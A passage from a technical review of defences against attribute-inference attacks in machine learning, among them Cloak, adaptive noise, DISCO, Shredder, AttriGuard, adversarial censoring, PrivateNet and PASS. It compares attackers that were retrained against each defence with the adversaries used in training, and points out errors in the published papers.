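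No method of shortlisting features was best on every data set. One of the two most successful used the mutual information between each feature and the task label and ignored identity altogether, which casts doubt on how much single-feature privacy scores add. The ranking is rough because it uses the ratio of privacy gained to accuracy lost, which Shaowang and colleagues acknowledge can become very large when both changes are tiny.

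An exhaustive search also needs a final test on new people, because the set with the lowest measured leakage out of thousands may rank first partly by chance.

### When explanations leak the attribute

Companies sometimes publish importance scores to explain a decision. A lender might tell an applicant that income raised their score by 12 points and age lowered it by 5. Unlike the F-values in NeuroPriv, which describe a whole group, such an explanation describes one person and can reveal that person's data.

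For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is w_j(x_j − m_j), where w_j is the model's weight, x_j is the person's value and m_j is the average. If the weight for age is 2, the average age is 40 and the explanation gives age a score of +20, the person is 50. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Toma and Kikuchi proved that an attacker can recover a person's data exactly from the exact Shapley values of a linear model. In another, Luo and colleagues recovered approximate data from explanations by commercial services, and the features that mattered most to the model were the easiest to recover.

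In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, Duddu and Boutet (2022) trained classifiers to infer race and sex from four kinds of explanation. They used data on income, criminal defendants, law students and credit applicants. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive guesses that are correct with the share of positive cases found.

The explanations clearly leaked race when it was an input to the model that predicted reoffending. The attack on explanations had an F1 score between 0.95 and 1.00 for race, compared with 0.69 for an attack that used only the model's predictions. When Duddu and Boutet removed race and sex from the inputs, the attack on explanations scored between 0.63 and 0.65 for race, and the attack on predictions scored 0.64. Across all four data sets, without these inputs, the attack on explanations averaged about 0.83 for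 race and 0.77 for sex, and the attack on predictions averaged about 0.83 and 0.79.

Duddu and Boutet nevertheless conclude that explanations leak more than predictions in both situations, and Oksuz and colleagues repeat this conclusion. The published figures support it only when the private attribute is an input. Some of the high scores also reflect unequal group sizes. In the credit data, one attack placed everyone in the larger racial group, which made up about 70% of people, and still had an F1 score of 0.82. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing every attack with guesses based on group sizes and with the same attack run without explanations.

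*Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences against this attack: training the model on synthetic data, training it with differential privacy, and adding noise to the explanations. In the best case, a defence reduced the risk of the attack by 49.47% while preserving the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. On the credit data, differentially private training lowered the model's accuracy from 75% to 69% at the loosest privacy setting and to 38% at the strictest. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that such training protects the people in the training data, but not necessarily the person whose data an explanation describes. A defender who protects features but releases detailed explanations of the same data may therefore still reveal the attribute.

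## How well does adding noise to features or removing them work?

Adding noise and removing features work best when the private attribute appears in parts of the data that the task doesn't use. Attackers who retrain on protected data usually recover some of the private information, and hiding more of it lowers task accuracy. In the NeuroPriv study, for example, masking eight brain-wave features didn't lower task accuracy but left many people identifiable. Other methods learn where to add noise or which features to remove.

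### Finding the pixels a task does not need

Cloak, which Mireshghallah and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021, is the clearest example. Suppose someone wants a cloud service to tell whether the person in a photograph is smiling, without revealing anything else. Cloak works on the image itself, so its features are pixel values, three for each pixel in a colour image. It starts from a trained smile classifier, which it leaves unchanged, and has four steps:

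1. Give every pixel value i its own noise scale σ_i, which starts near zero.
2. Train the scales to be as large as possible while the classifier still gives correct answers. A cap stops any scale from growing without limit.
3. Replace every value whose scale ends up above a threshold T with a learned constant.
4. Send the image, in which the remaining values carry only a little noise.

The second step minimises this loss:

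L = −log[(1/n) Σ_i σ_i²] + λ · E[−Σ_k y_k log f_k(x + r)].

Here n is the number of pixel values, x is the image and r is the noise. The classifier gives answer k the probability f_k(x + r), and y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The first term favours more noise because it falls by the same amount each time the average variance doubles. The second term is the classifier's ordinary training loss, averaged over images and random draws of noise, and it rises when noise causes mistakes. The constant λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to noise. Noise on the mouth soon causes mistakes, so the scales there stay small, while those in the background grow towards the cap.

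Most scales end up either near zero or near the cap, so the exact threshold makes little difference. The image that leaves the phone is

x_s = b ∘ (x + r) + (1 − b) ∘ μ,

where ∘ multiplies value by value, μ holds the constants, and b_i is 1 if σ_i is below T and 0 otherwise. The published paper has this condition the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would send the pixels the classifier does not need and delete the ones it does.

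Cloak trains the constants to keep the classifier accurate. Black pixels would hide just as much, but a classifier that has never seen a mostly black face might make more mistakes. The constants are the same for everyone, so they reveal nothing about the person. The classifier was slightly less accurate when it was sent the noisy pixels instead, and Mireshghallah and colleagues warn that those pixels could still contain some private information.

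They also give an upper limit on how much information about the unneeded features gets through the noise. Stated correctly, it is

I ≤ ½ Σ_i log₂(1 + v_i/σ_i²) bits,

where v_i is the variance of pixel value i across images. The published version contains an extra factor of (2πe)ⁿ, which should cancel because it appears in both the entropy of the noisy image and the entropy of the noise. It adds about two bits per pixel value, or roughly 308,000 bits for the face photographs in their tests. The published version also replaces the variances v_i with the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which is correct only if every value gets the same amount of noise.

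Neither error affects the training, because the loss uses average noise instead of this limit. As a result, a low loss does not guarantee a low limit. If two pixel values have noise variances of 25 and 0, the average is the same as if both had 12.5, but the limit is infinite because the second value has no noise added. Even a finite limit on total information may not show that a particular attribute is protected, since a person's sex takes only one bit to encode.

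### Attackers who retrain

Mireshghallah and colleagues tested Cloak on the CelebA face photographs. The task was to detect smiling, and the private attributes were glasses and black hair. Before protection, the smile classifier was right 91.8% of the time, and the attackers' classifiers were right 96.4% of the time for glasses and 88.2% for black hair.

| Attacker | Pixel values replaced | Attack accuracy | Cost to smile detection |
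|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 95.6% | About 50% | 5.16 percentage points |
| Retrained on protected photographs | 98.3% | About 50% | 12.9 percentage points |

Against the retrained attackers, smile accuracy fell to 78.9%. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs can fail on protected ones just because they differ from its training data. Retraining removes this problem, so the second row is better evidence that the private information has been removed.

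The researchers treat 50% as chance, which is right only if half of the test photographs show the attribute. Fewer than one in ten people in the full CelebA collection wear glasses, so always answering "no" would be right more than 90% of the time, and a retrained attacker would at least learn to do that. A score of 50% therefore suggests that the researchers either balanced the photographs or trained the attacker badly.

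When Cloak replaced the same share of pixels, glasses were easier to detect than hair colour. The pixels that reveal a smile overlap more with those that reveal glasses than with those that reveal hair colour, perhaps because a smile also changes the cheeks and the skin around the eyes. Cloak never uses private labels, so it cannot target those shared pixels first. It can hide the glasses only by shrinking the visible area further, which also removes some evidence of the smile.

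Samuelson points out that an attacker can't retrain on a list of people's private attributes and a separate collection of protected records unless something links the two. This is an obstacle only if the attacker cannot run the defence. If Cloak were part of a phone app, anyone could put their own labelled photographs through it and train on the results. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave their retrained attacker an unlimited supply of protected images.

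### Choosing what to hide in each image

Cloak hides the same pixel positions in every photograph. Mouths are not always in the same place, so it has to leave a fairly large area visible. Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, instead use a small network that decides how much noise each pixel of a particular image should get. The released value is

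x′_i = w_i x_i + (1 − w_i) v_i,

where v_i is random noise with variance 1 and the network chooses the weight w_i. A weight near 1 leaves the pixel almost unchanged, and a weight near 0 replaces it with almost pure noise. In training, the classification loss pushes up the weights that the task needs, and a penalty of −λ ln(1 − w_i) pushes all of them down. For smile detection, the network left only the area around the mouth visible, and only in the green colour channel.

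The attackers were trained on the noisy images, and the task classifier was retrained for both adaptive noise and Cloak. In one test, the task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five, and the private attribute was the digit itself. With task accuracy at 98%, the attacker identified the digit 48% of the time with adaptive noise and 97.8% of the time with Cloak. Cloak uses a fixed mask, which probably has to leave almost every useful pixel visible because digits vary so much in shape.

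Adaptive noise did much better than Cloak, but the leak was still substantial. An attacker who knew only whether a digit was below five would have five possibilities left and would guess right about 20% of the time. The attacker who also saw the noisy images was right 48% of the time.

*DISCO*, by Singh, Chopra and colleagues, selects features to remove at an inner layer of the network. The network in the kiosk example outputs 512 grids of numbers, called channels, each recording where a certain pattern appears. For each image, a scoring network rates the channels, and DISCO sets some of them to zero before the device sends the rest. During training, an adversary tries to predict a specified private attribute from the remaining channels, and the scoring network learns to make the adversary fail while keeping the channels useful for the task. The encoder is trained only for the task.

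The researchers found that channels often contain much the same information, so an attacker could recover a hidden detail from the channels left after others are removed. DISCO can reduce this problem by cutting the image into tiles and assigning each tile to a separate channel before the encoder processes them. Removing a channel is then more likely to remove information that the others lack.

On CelebA, DISCO reduced an attacker's accuracy at predicting gender, the private attribute, from 72.9% to 61.2%, while accuracy at the intended task of detecting smiles fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%. The attacker was a new classifier trained on protected features. About 58% of CelebA's photographs are of women, so always guessing "woman" would be right about 58% of the time, or 50% if the test images were balanced. Measured as accuracy above guessing, between a fifth and a half of the leakage therefore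 remained.

Singh and colleagues also compared DISCO with two methods that train the encoder itself to hide the attribute. The training-time adversaries did little better than guessing against all three defences, but new attackers predicted gender with 61.2% to 78.0% accuracy. The researchers warn that testing only against the training-time adversary can give a false sense of privacy.

DISCO was less effective when the private attribute was closely related to the task. When the task was to detect smiling, the attacker's accuracy at detecting an open mouth fell only from 81.4% to 78.3%. Its accuracy at detecting a big nose fell from 61.6% to 55.9%, which removed about half of its advantage over guessing if the images were balanced. Choosing channels separately for each image doesn't help much when the channels that reveal a smile also reveal an open mouth.

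### Noise inside the network

In split inference, the device can add noise to the features before sending them. Enough random noise will hide almost any information in them, including what the task needs. When Singh and colleagues added Gaussian noise until they could no longer reconstruct the input image, task accuracy was close to random guessing.

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, looked for noise that the rest of the network could tolerate. They froze the network and trained a list of noise values, one for each feature, with the loss

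L = classification loss − α Σ_i |n_i|.

The second term, weighted by α, rewards noise values n_i of large magnitude. If private labels are available, another term rewards noise that makes a classifier predict the private attribute badly.

Noise that stayed the same for every query would be easy to subtract, so Shredder draws new noise each time. It first fits a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, to the trained noise and records how the features rank by noise value. The researchers collected 20 such distributions, each with its ranking. For each query, the device picks one of the 20 at random, draws new values from it and assigns them to the features according to the ranking.

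This procedure makes the noise fairly predictable. If the device draws 10,000 values from a distribution and sorts them, the middle values typically vary between draws by about a hundredth of the distribution's scale, and only the few largest and smallest vary much. Because each position in the sorted list always goes to the same feature, the device adds one of 20 nearly fixed patterns, one for each noise distribution. An attacker who extracted the recipes from a device could try subtracting each pattern and keep the result that looked most like ordinary features.

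Across six networks, Shredder reduced the measured information about the input by 74.70%, with an average accuracy loss of 1.58%. In a later comparison on handwritten digits, Cloak removed 18.4% more information than Shredder when almost no accuracy was lost. Neither measurement involved an attacker, so these results do not show how well anyone could predict a private attribute.

### Changes designed to mislead a classifier

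A defender can also try to make the attacker's classifier give wrong answers while leaving most of the private information in the data. Tiny changes chosen for that purpose can often fool image classifiers. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) used this weakness to protect people's app ratings, from which an attacker might guess where they live.

The defender trains its own classifier to predict a person's city from their ratings. For each of 25 cities, it then looks for the fewest rating changes that would make the classifier choose that city. Finally, it picks one city at random and makes the corresponding changes. The probability of picking city i is

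M_i = p_i / (μ · c_i + λ),

where p_i is the share of people who live there and c_i is the number of ratings to change. The constants μ and λ make the probabilities add up to one and keep the average number of changes within a budget. Cities that need more changes are chosen less often than their population would suggest. The defender does not need to know where the user really lives.

The test of AttriGuard used ratings from 16,238 people. Without protection, most attacks guessed the right city between 38% and 44% of the time. Always guessing the most common city was right 10% of the time. Changing three or four ratings per person lowered the accuracy of several attacks to below 10%. One attacker retrained a neural network on ratings AttriGuard had processed, but did almost no better than the same network without retraining. When the attacker and defender trained on data from entirely different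 people, attack accuracy stayed below 15%.

These results are good, even against attackers who adapted, but they depend on the attackers Jia and Gong tried. People had rated about 23 apps on average, so changing four ratings leaves about 19 that reveal as much as before. An attacker who could spot the false ratings could ignore them. Jia and Gong tried one attack that cleans the data first. It resisted the defence better than most attacks, but its accuracy still fell towards 10% as they changed more ratings. They left open the wider problem of detecting the changes.

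An attacker can sometimes easily undo much of such a defence. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) protects text by adding characters that disrupt a language model's attempt to infer facts about the writer. Against Llama 2, the defence cut attack accuracy from 53.71% to 1.71%, but accuracy rose to 27.43% when the attacker deleted up to 64 characters from the end of the text. Against the newer Llama 3.1, deleting characters barely helped the attacker, but accuracy rose from zero to 33.90% when the attacker first had GPT-4o remove suspicious passages. The researchers describe the defence as robust because these figures are well below those for unprotected text. Still, a simple cleaning step restored about half of the original accuracy in each case.

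### Images that only one model can read

In April 2026, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations*, proposed changing an image so that only one authorised classifier can use it. An encoder compresses the image into 512 numbers, a mask removes the less useful ones, and a decoder turns the rest into a new image. The training loss is

L = L_task + λ · L_KL.

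The first term is the authorised classifier's loss on the new image. The second penalises numbers that differ from standard random noise, which discourages the encoder from passing on information that the classifier does not need. The loss does not require the new image to resemble the original.

To build the mask, the researchers score each of the 512 numbers on how far it departs from random noise and how strongly it affects the classifier's loss. They average the two scores and remove the numbers whose average falls below a threshold. The same mask applies to every image.

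On a set of images in 100 classes, the authorised classifier's accuracy fell from 88.34% to 72.23%. Three other classifiers were right about 1% of the time on the new images, which is no better than guessing. Most of this effect remained without the mask: the authorised classifiers were right 67% to 71% of the time, and the others averaged just over 1%.

All four classifiers predicted the same 100 classes, so this experiment does not test attribute inference. The new image must still contain plenty of information about the class, because the authorised classifier could predict it. The other classifiers failed because nobody had trained them on such images. An attacker with a copy of the authorised classifier could predict the class correctly 72.23% of the time.

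A smaller experiment comes closer to the privacy problem. In the authorised task, a classifier told living things from objects with 96.75% accuracy. Another classifier tried to identify which of ten classes the picture showed, and its accuracy fell from 76.20% to 17.64%. But six of the classes are living things and four are objects, so an attacker could ignore the image, guess a class from the authorised answer, and be right about 19% of the time. The second classifier did worse than this, so it was not making good use of the image. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who retrain, and that such attackers might recover some accuracy.

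### What a defender needs

These methods differ in how much access and cooperation they require:

| Defence | What changes | Private labels | Task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak | The same pixels in every image | Not needed | Stays the same |
| Adaptive noise | Different pixels in each image | Not needed | Retrained with the noise network |
| Shredder | Features at an inner layer | Optional | Split, but otherwise unchanged |
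| DISCO | Channels at an inner layer | Needed | Split and retrained |
| AttriGuard | A few ratings | Needed from other users | Stays the same |
| Feature compression | The whole image | Not needed | Stays the same |

Cloak can be used even if the service provider does not reveal its classifier, because the defender can train a substitute and use it to find the unneeded pixels. In one test, pixels chosen this way worked about as well as those chosen with the real classifier. Feature compression needs the real classifier during training, because it calculates how changes in the image affect that particular classifier.

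With adaptive noise, users have to trust the provider more. Kariyappa and colleagues expect the provider, which has the data, to train the noise network and give it to users. A dishonest provider could supply a network that leaves private details visible. The researchers suggest that users or independent developers check the network on public data, but they would have to train attack models for each attribute they care about.

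The main advantage of all these methods is speed. In Cloak's tests, a standard image classifier took 0.0145 seconds per image without protection and 0.0148 seconds with Cloak. A cryptographic method from 2020 took 12.96 seconds. In adaptive noise, the noise network needed about 5% as much computation as the task classifier for small images and less than 0.5% for larger ones.

### When noise can be averaged away

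Most of these experiments release one protected copy of each person's data. A camera might release 25 a second. If someone stands still and the device adds fresh, independent noise to every frame, an attacker can average the frames, just as an attacker can average pixels that carry the same signal. Noise with standard deviation s shrinks to s/√N after N frames, so the limit on the information about a feature with variance 1 becomes

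½ log₂(1 + N/s²) bits.

With s = 5, the limit rises from 0.028 bits for one frame to 0.5 bits after one second (25 frames) and 4.3 bits after 10,000 frames.

Averaging works only if the attacker can tell which releases belong to the same person, the underlying features stay roughly the same, and the noise differs between releases. The noise doesn't have to average to zero, because an attacker can learn a constant shift from other people's data and subtract it.

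Adaptive noise is vulnerable if someone submits the same photograph repeatedly. Suppose the network gives a pixel a weight of 0.1, so that each release contains 0.1 times the pixel plus 0.9 times random noise. If the attacker averages N copies and divides by 0.1, the remaining error has a standard deviation of 9/√N, which falls from 9 with one copy to 0.09 with 10,000. The attacker can work out the weight from how much the copies vary. The network's final step always produces a weight above zero, so enough copies would in principle reveal every pixel.

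Shredder assumes an attacker with unlimited observations, but its noise does not protect against averaging either. Over many queries with the same image, its 20 noise patterns average to one fixed pattern. That pattern is the same for every user, so an attacker can learn and subtract it.

Testing one image at a time would miss information that could leak across several images. Averaging cannot restore a pixel that Cloak has replaced with a constant, but Cloak's mask stays in place while people move, so different parts of a face could pass through the visible area during a video. DISCO chooses channels separately for each image, so several photographs of one person could reveal channels that no single photograph would.

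Jia and Gong limited AttriGuard to a single release of someone's data and warned that an attacker who saw earlier versions could learn more. If the defender picked a new false city each time, the attacker could compare the versions and find the ratings that kept changing.

A defender can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise by generating it once and sending the same protected copy every time. This works for data that does not change, such as a stored photograph. If the features change and the defender reuses the noise, subtracting one release from another cancels the noise and reveals exactly how the features changed. Anyone who receives the same protected copy twice can also tell that both came from the same person.

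## Can a network be trained not to extract private features?

A defender can train the encoder to leave the private attribute out of its features, instead of adding noise to features or deleting them. Researchers call this censoring. It usually stops the classifier that the defender trained against from inferring the attribute, but a new classifier trained afterwards often recovers much of what seemed hidden.

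### A game between encoder and adversary

Censoring needs a stand-in for the attacker. While the network learns its task, the defender also trains a classifier, the training-time adversary, to predict the private attribute from the features. Training then adjusts the encoder so that the task classifier does well and the adversary does badly. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied this idea to sensitive attributes, and traced it back to work by Schmidhuber in 1991. In the notation used earlier, with A for the adversary, the objective is

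min over E and C, max over A, of the average of [−log p_C(y|z) + γ log p_A(s|z)], where z = E(x).

Here p_C(y|z) is the probability the task classifier gives the correct task label, and p_A(s|z) is the probability the adversary gives the true private attribute. Training the adversary raises the second term, and training the encoder lowers it. The constant γ sets how much hiding the attribute matters relative to the task. Without the first term, the encoder could output the same numbers for everyone, which would hide everything but be useless for the task. Edwards and Storkey's version has an optional third term that rewards features from which a decoder can rebuild the input, for defenders who want to reuse the features for other tasks.

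Ideally, the defender would fully train the adversary after every small change to the encoder. That would take far too long, so in practice the defender alternates between small updates to each. Edwards and Storkey call this a heuristic and give no guarantee that it converges. They also found that when the adversary is almost always right, the encoder gets little guidance, because small changes to the encoder barely affect the adversary's predictions. If the adversary is too weak, the guidance is uninformative. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above 90%, and the encoder's when that accuracy fell below 60%.

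Gradient reversal trains the encoder and the adversary at the same time. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) originally devised it in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* to make a network produce similar features for images from two sources, so that a classifier trained on one source would work on the other. They placed an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes features forward unchanged. Training uses gradients, passed backwards through the network, to change each weight so that the loss falls. The extra layer multiplies these gradients by −λ, where λ is a positive constant, before they reach the encoder. The adversary's weights therefore change to reduce its loss, while the encoder's weights change to increase it. Gomasta and colleagues trained their NeuroPriv encoder this way.

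*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal as a saddle point, where neither side can improve its own result by changing alone. At such a point the adversary may do no better than guessing, but this shows only that one classifier fails to recover the private attribute. This limitation mattered less for Edwards and Storkey, who predicted income from census records and wanted the predictions not to depend on gender. Fairness of this kind requires only the classifier that makes the decision to ignore gender, whereas privacy requires that no classifier can recover it, including any trained later.

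### Confusing the adversary instead of making it wrong

Lowering log p_A(s|z) favours features that make the adversary confidently wrong over features that make it uncertain. This can fail to hide a two-valued attribute. If the adversary calls every woman a man and every man a woman, the features still separate the two groups perfectly, and an attacker only has to swap the labels. An adversary that kept learning would soon swap them itself, so the risk is greatest when the adversary is fixed or learns slowly. With five age groups, a wrong answer rules out only one group, but an attacker could still undo errors that followed a pattern, such as always naming the next group up.

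The confusion loss instead pushes the adversary towards giving every answer the same probability:

L_con = ‖q − (1/K, …, 1/K)‖²,

where q is the adversary's list of probabilities for the K values of the private attribute. For gender, the loss is zero when the adversary gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It is 0.32 when the adversary gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and also 0.32 when it gives the wrong answer 0.9. Confident mistakes therefore bring the encoder no reward.

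### PrivateNet

Li and Cavallaro tried the confusion loss on the emotion network for advertising kiosks, and called the result PrivateNet. They used 15,338 photographs of faces, each labelled by about 40 people on average, and minimised

L = (1 − λ) · task loss + λ · confusion loss.

They trained a separate network for each combination of private attribute and protected layer. They then measured how well the training-time adversary and a new classifier, trained on the finished network's features, could each predict the attribute. All figures in the table are percentages.

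| Private attribute | Features | No defence | Training-time adversary | Retrained attacker | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ResNet-18 | 74.97 | 51.27 | 72.81 | 89.40 |
| Gender | Second module | 63.30 | 49.91 | 62.43 | Not given |
| Age group | ResNet-18 | 68.20 | 20.18 | 59.29 | 89.83 |
| Age group | Second module | 57.20 | 21.28 | 56.88 | 89.86 |

PrivateNet looks almost perfect against the training-time adversary, whose accuracy is close to that of random guessing (50% for gender and 20% for the five age groups). But the retrained attacker predicted gender from the ResNet-18 features with 72.81% accuracy, only about two percentage points lower than with no defence, so it kept 91% of its advantage over random guessing. Emotion accuracy also fell, from 91.10% to 89.40%. Li and Cavallaro report one accuracy figure per network and no range, so even the small gain in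 privacy may be due to chance.

Age was better protected in the ResNet-18 features, where the retrained attacker's accuracy fell by nearly nine points. How much leakage remained depends on how the ages were distributed. The attacker kept 82% of its advantage over random guessing. But if half the faces belonged to one age group, always guessing that group would be right 50% of the time, and the attacker would have kept only 51% of its advantage over that strategy. In the second module's features, the defence made almost no difference to either attribute.

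The table also shows less leakage from the second module's features than from ResNet-18's, even with no defence. Li and Cavallaro attribute this to later features being more relevant to the task. Some of the drop may simply be due to a weaker attacker, because they attacked the ResNet-18 features with a whole module followed by a final layer, but the second module's features with only a final layer.

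They also trained networks with Edwards and Storkey's loss, which rewards a network when the adversary guesses wrong. From the second module's features, the adversary used in training predicted gender with 43.53% accuracy, but the retrained attacker reached 87.84%, close to the 88.22% of a classifier given the original photographs. The attacker had reached 63.30% without any defence, so this training apparently made gender easier to infer. The paper's text attributes the 87.84% to the ResNet-18 features instead, but it would exceed the undefended accuracy there too.

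For age, the confusion loss did better on the ResNet-18 features, where the retrained attacker reached 59.29% instead of 62.58%, but worse on the second module's features, where the attacker reached 56.88% instead of 54.17%. Li and Cavallaro conclude that PrivateNet protects against both known and unknown adversaries, but their figures for gender do not support this.

A defender can increase λ to get more protection. As λ rose, the retrained attacker predicted age less accurately, but the network also predicted emotion less accurately. The training-time adversary's accuracy was close to chance at most values of λ, so it would not have helped a defender choose among them. Once trained, PrivateNet has the practical advantage of being the same size as the original network and taking about the same time per image, roughly 11 milliseconds.

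### Why a new attacker can succeed

The defender can only estimate the mutual information I(S;Z) between the private attribute and the features, and a weak adversary makes the estimate too low. An appendix to the PASS paper by Chen and colleagues shows what the estimate misses:

estimated leakage = I(S;Z) − average KL[p(s|z) ‖ p_A(s|z)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adversary's probabilities are from the correct ones. Training can lower the estimate by removing private information from the features, or by arranging that information so that this particular adversary decodes it incorrectly.

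Suppose the features are two numbers that have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. An adversary that only computes a weighted sum of them may do no better than guessing, so the estimated leakage would be zero, but a small neural network could learn the rule and predict gender perfectly.

Using a stronger adversary during training reduces this problem. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may uncover what a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength. But the retrained attacker can have an advantage even if it isn't a bigger network, because it can train on fixed features for as long as necessary, while the original adversary has to adjust to features that change after every update.

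### Censoring and de-censoring

Song and Shmatikov gave their retrained attacker the same design as the training-time adversary, a network with two hidden layers. They point out that an earlier study found much less leakage after censoring because it tested with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary used in training.

They also tested an information-theoretic form of censoring that has no adversary. It penalises the total information that the features carry about the input, and trains a decoder to rebuild the input from the features and the true private attribute. Since the decoder already receives the attribute, the features do not need to contain it. The table shows accuracy in percent without censoring, with adversarial censoring and with information-theoretic censoring.

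| Data and private attribute | Uncensored: task | Uncensored: attack | Adversarial: task | Adversarial: attack | Information: task | Information: attack | Guessing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, age | 84.33 | 32.52 | 80.16 | 32.00 | 82.63 | 26.60 | 16.00 |
| UTKFace, race | 90.38 | 62.18 | 90.15 | 53.28 | 88.15 | 53.30 | 42.52 |
| FaceScrub, identity | 98.77 | 33.65 | 97.90 | 30.23 | 97.66 | 10.61 | 1.42 |
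| Tweets, author | 76.22 | 38.46 | 57.97 | 34.27 | Not tested | Not tested | 6.93 |
| Yelp reviews, author | 57.81 | 33.09 | 56.79 | 27.32 | Not tested | Not tested | 15.88 |
| Photo albums, same photo | 77.34 | 87.95 | 52.02 | 69.96 | 29.64 | 82.02 | 68.50 |

Adversarial censoring did worst on the tweets, where it lowered task accuracy by 18 points and the attacker's accuracy by only four. It did best on UTKFace, where it removed almost half of the attacker's advantage over guessing and barely lowered task accuracy. Raising γ to strengthen the censoring lowered task accuracy on FaceScrub and the tweets with little effect on the attack, and made the attack on UTKFace and the Yelp reviews more accurate.

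Song and Shmatikov then showed that an attacker could recover some of what censoring had hidden. The attacker first trains an uncensored network to predict the private attribute from labelled inputs, then trains a layer to convert each input's censored features into the uncensored network's features for that input. Finally, the attacker trains a classifier on the converted features. On UTKFace, this de-censoring raised the attack's accuracy from 53.28% to 59.38%, restoring most of the leakage that adversarial censoring had removed.

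On FaceScrub, de-censoring raised identification from 30.23% to 40.37%, a gain of 10.14 points (the paper prints 12.24). This is higher than the 33.65% for uncensored features. De-censoring cannot add information, since it uses only the censored features at the time of the attack. The ordinary attack must therefore have missed a good deal of the information in the features, and the 33.65% probably understates how much the original features revealed.

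Information-theoretic censoring clearly removed some private information in Song and Shmatikov's experiments, although they conclude that censoring cannot suppress it. On FaceScrub, it cut the accuracy of identifying people from 33.65% to 10.61%, while accuracy at the intended task, predicting gender, fell by only about one point. De-censoring raised identification to 16.40%, which is still high among 500 people. On photographs of places, where the task was to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, censoring cut accuracy at naming the type of scene from 31.03% to 2.29%, and de-censoring raised it only to 3.10%, compared with 1.37% for guessing.

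Censoring the last layer also leaves earlier layers unchanged, so someone with the model can still repurpose them to detect the private attribute. When the last layer of the FaceScrub network was censored at full strength, a model built on its third layer beat one trained from scratch by 5.59 points. Censoring the first layer prevented this, but at full strength it lowered gender accuracy by 45 points. At half strength, it lowered gender accuracy by only 1.66 points, and models built on any of the five layers gained at most 0.46 points over training from scratch.

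### Six defences against a retrained attacker

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six earlier defences on readings from phone motion sensors. The defences use the same kind of game and change the readings themselves. The task was to recognise activities such as walking, and the private attributes were gender and identity among 24 people. In what they call a probing attack, they retrained an attacker on the finished defence's output. The table gives the normalised accuracy gain, where 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means as accurate as on unprotected data.

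| Defence | What training does to the adversary | Gender: training-time | Gender: retrained | Identity: training-time | Identity: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALR | Makes it uncertain | 14.2% | 62.9% | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| BDQ | Makes it uncertain | 18.2% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 30.8% |
| MSDA | Both | 0.0% | 65.4% | 5.9% | 46.6% |
| GAP | Makes it wrong | 0.0% | 64.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |
| PPDAR | Makes it wrong | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.9% | 49.8% |
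| MaSS | Makes it wrong | 1.3% | 65.1% | 1.2% | 49.8% |

With MaSS, for example, the training-time adversary picked the right person 6.4% of the time and the retrained attacker 48.4% of the time. The two defences that aim to make the adversary uncertain leaked less to the retrained attacker, as expected from the argument for the confusion loss. But their results varied widely between the three runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

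All six defences reduced leakage. A classifier recognised gender from 98.0% of unprotected readings and identity from 91.7%, and MaSS lowered these figures to 83.7% and 48.4%. A defender who relied on the training-time adversary would have believed that almost no leakage remained.

The attacker in this test had many labelled readings and unlimited use of the defence. The same 24 people appeared in both the training and test data, which may have made gender easier to predict.

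### Replacing each sample with another

PASS, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, has no adversary. It keeps a pool of real samples from the training data, 4,096 by default, and replaces each new sample with one drawn at random from the pool. A network computes an embedding f(x) of the new sample, and every sample x′ in the pool has a learned embedding g(x′). The probability of drawing x′ is proportional to

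exp(cos(f(x), g(x′)) / 0.01),

where cos measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. The division by 0.01 makes the choice selective: if one substitute's cosine is 0.05 higher than another's, it is about 150 times as likely to be drawn.

The training loss has three parts. The first is lowest when the substitutes for men and those for women are each spread over the whole pool, so that the same substitute can stand for either. The second penalises substitutes whose useful label, such as the activity, differs from the original's. The third favours a small set of likely substitutes for each sample, so that the substitute still carries information about the original. The paper's main formula gives the second and third parts the wrong sign, but the derivation in the appendix has the correct signs.

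The first part replaces the adversary. A choice among 4,096 samples has at most 12 bits of uncertainty. If the uncertainty is the full 12 bits for men and for women alike, every substitute is equally likely for both, so seeing one reveals nothing about gender. This calculation gives an upper bound on how much the features could leak, whereas an adversary's loss gives a lower bound. The upper bound applies to the training data, and the defence may work less well on people who differ from those in that data.

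The table shows the normalised gains for PASS against retrained attackers. Chen and colleagues did not configure PASS to keep the attributes in the last column.

| Data | Private attributes | Attributes to keep | Other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Gender 0.0% | Spoken digit 96.5% | Identity 49.7%, age 46.4%, accent 27.6% |
| Motion | Gender 0.0%, identity 0.0% | Activity 98.1% | None tested |
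| Faces | Gender 4.9% | Smiling 98.3%, young 78.6% | High cheekbones 86.7%, open mouth 67.0%, attractive 58.1% |

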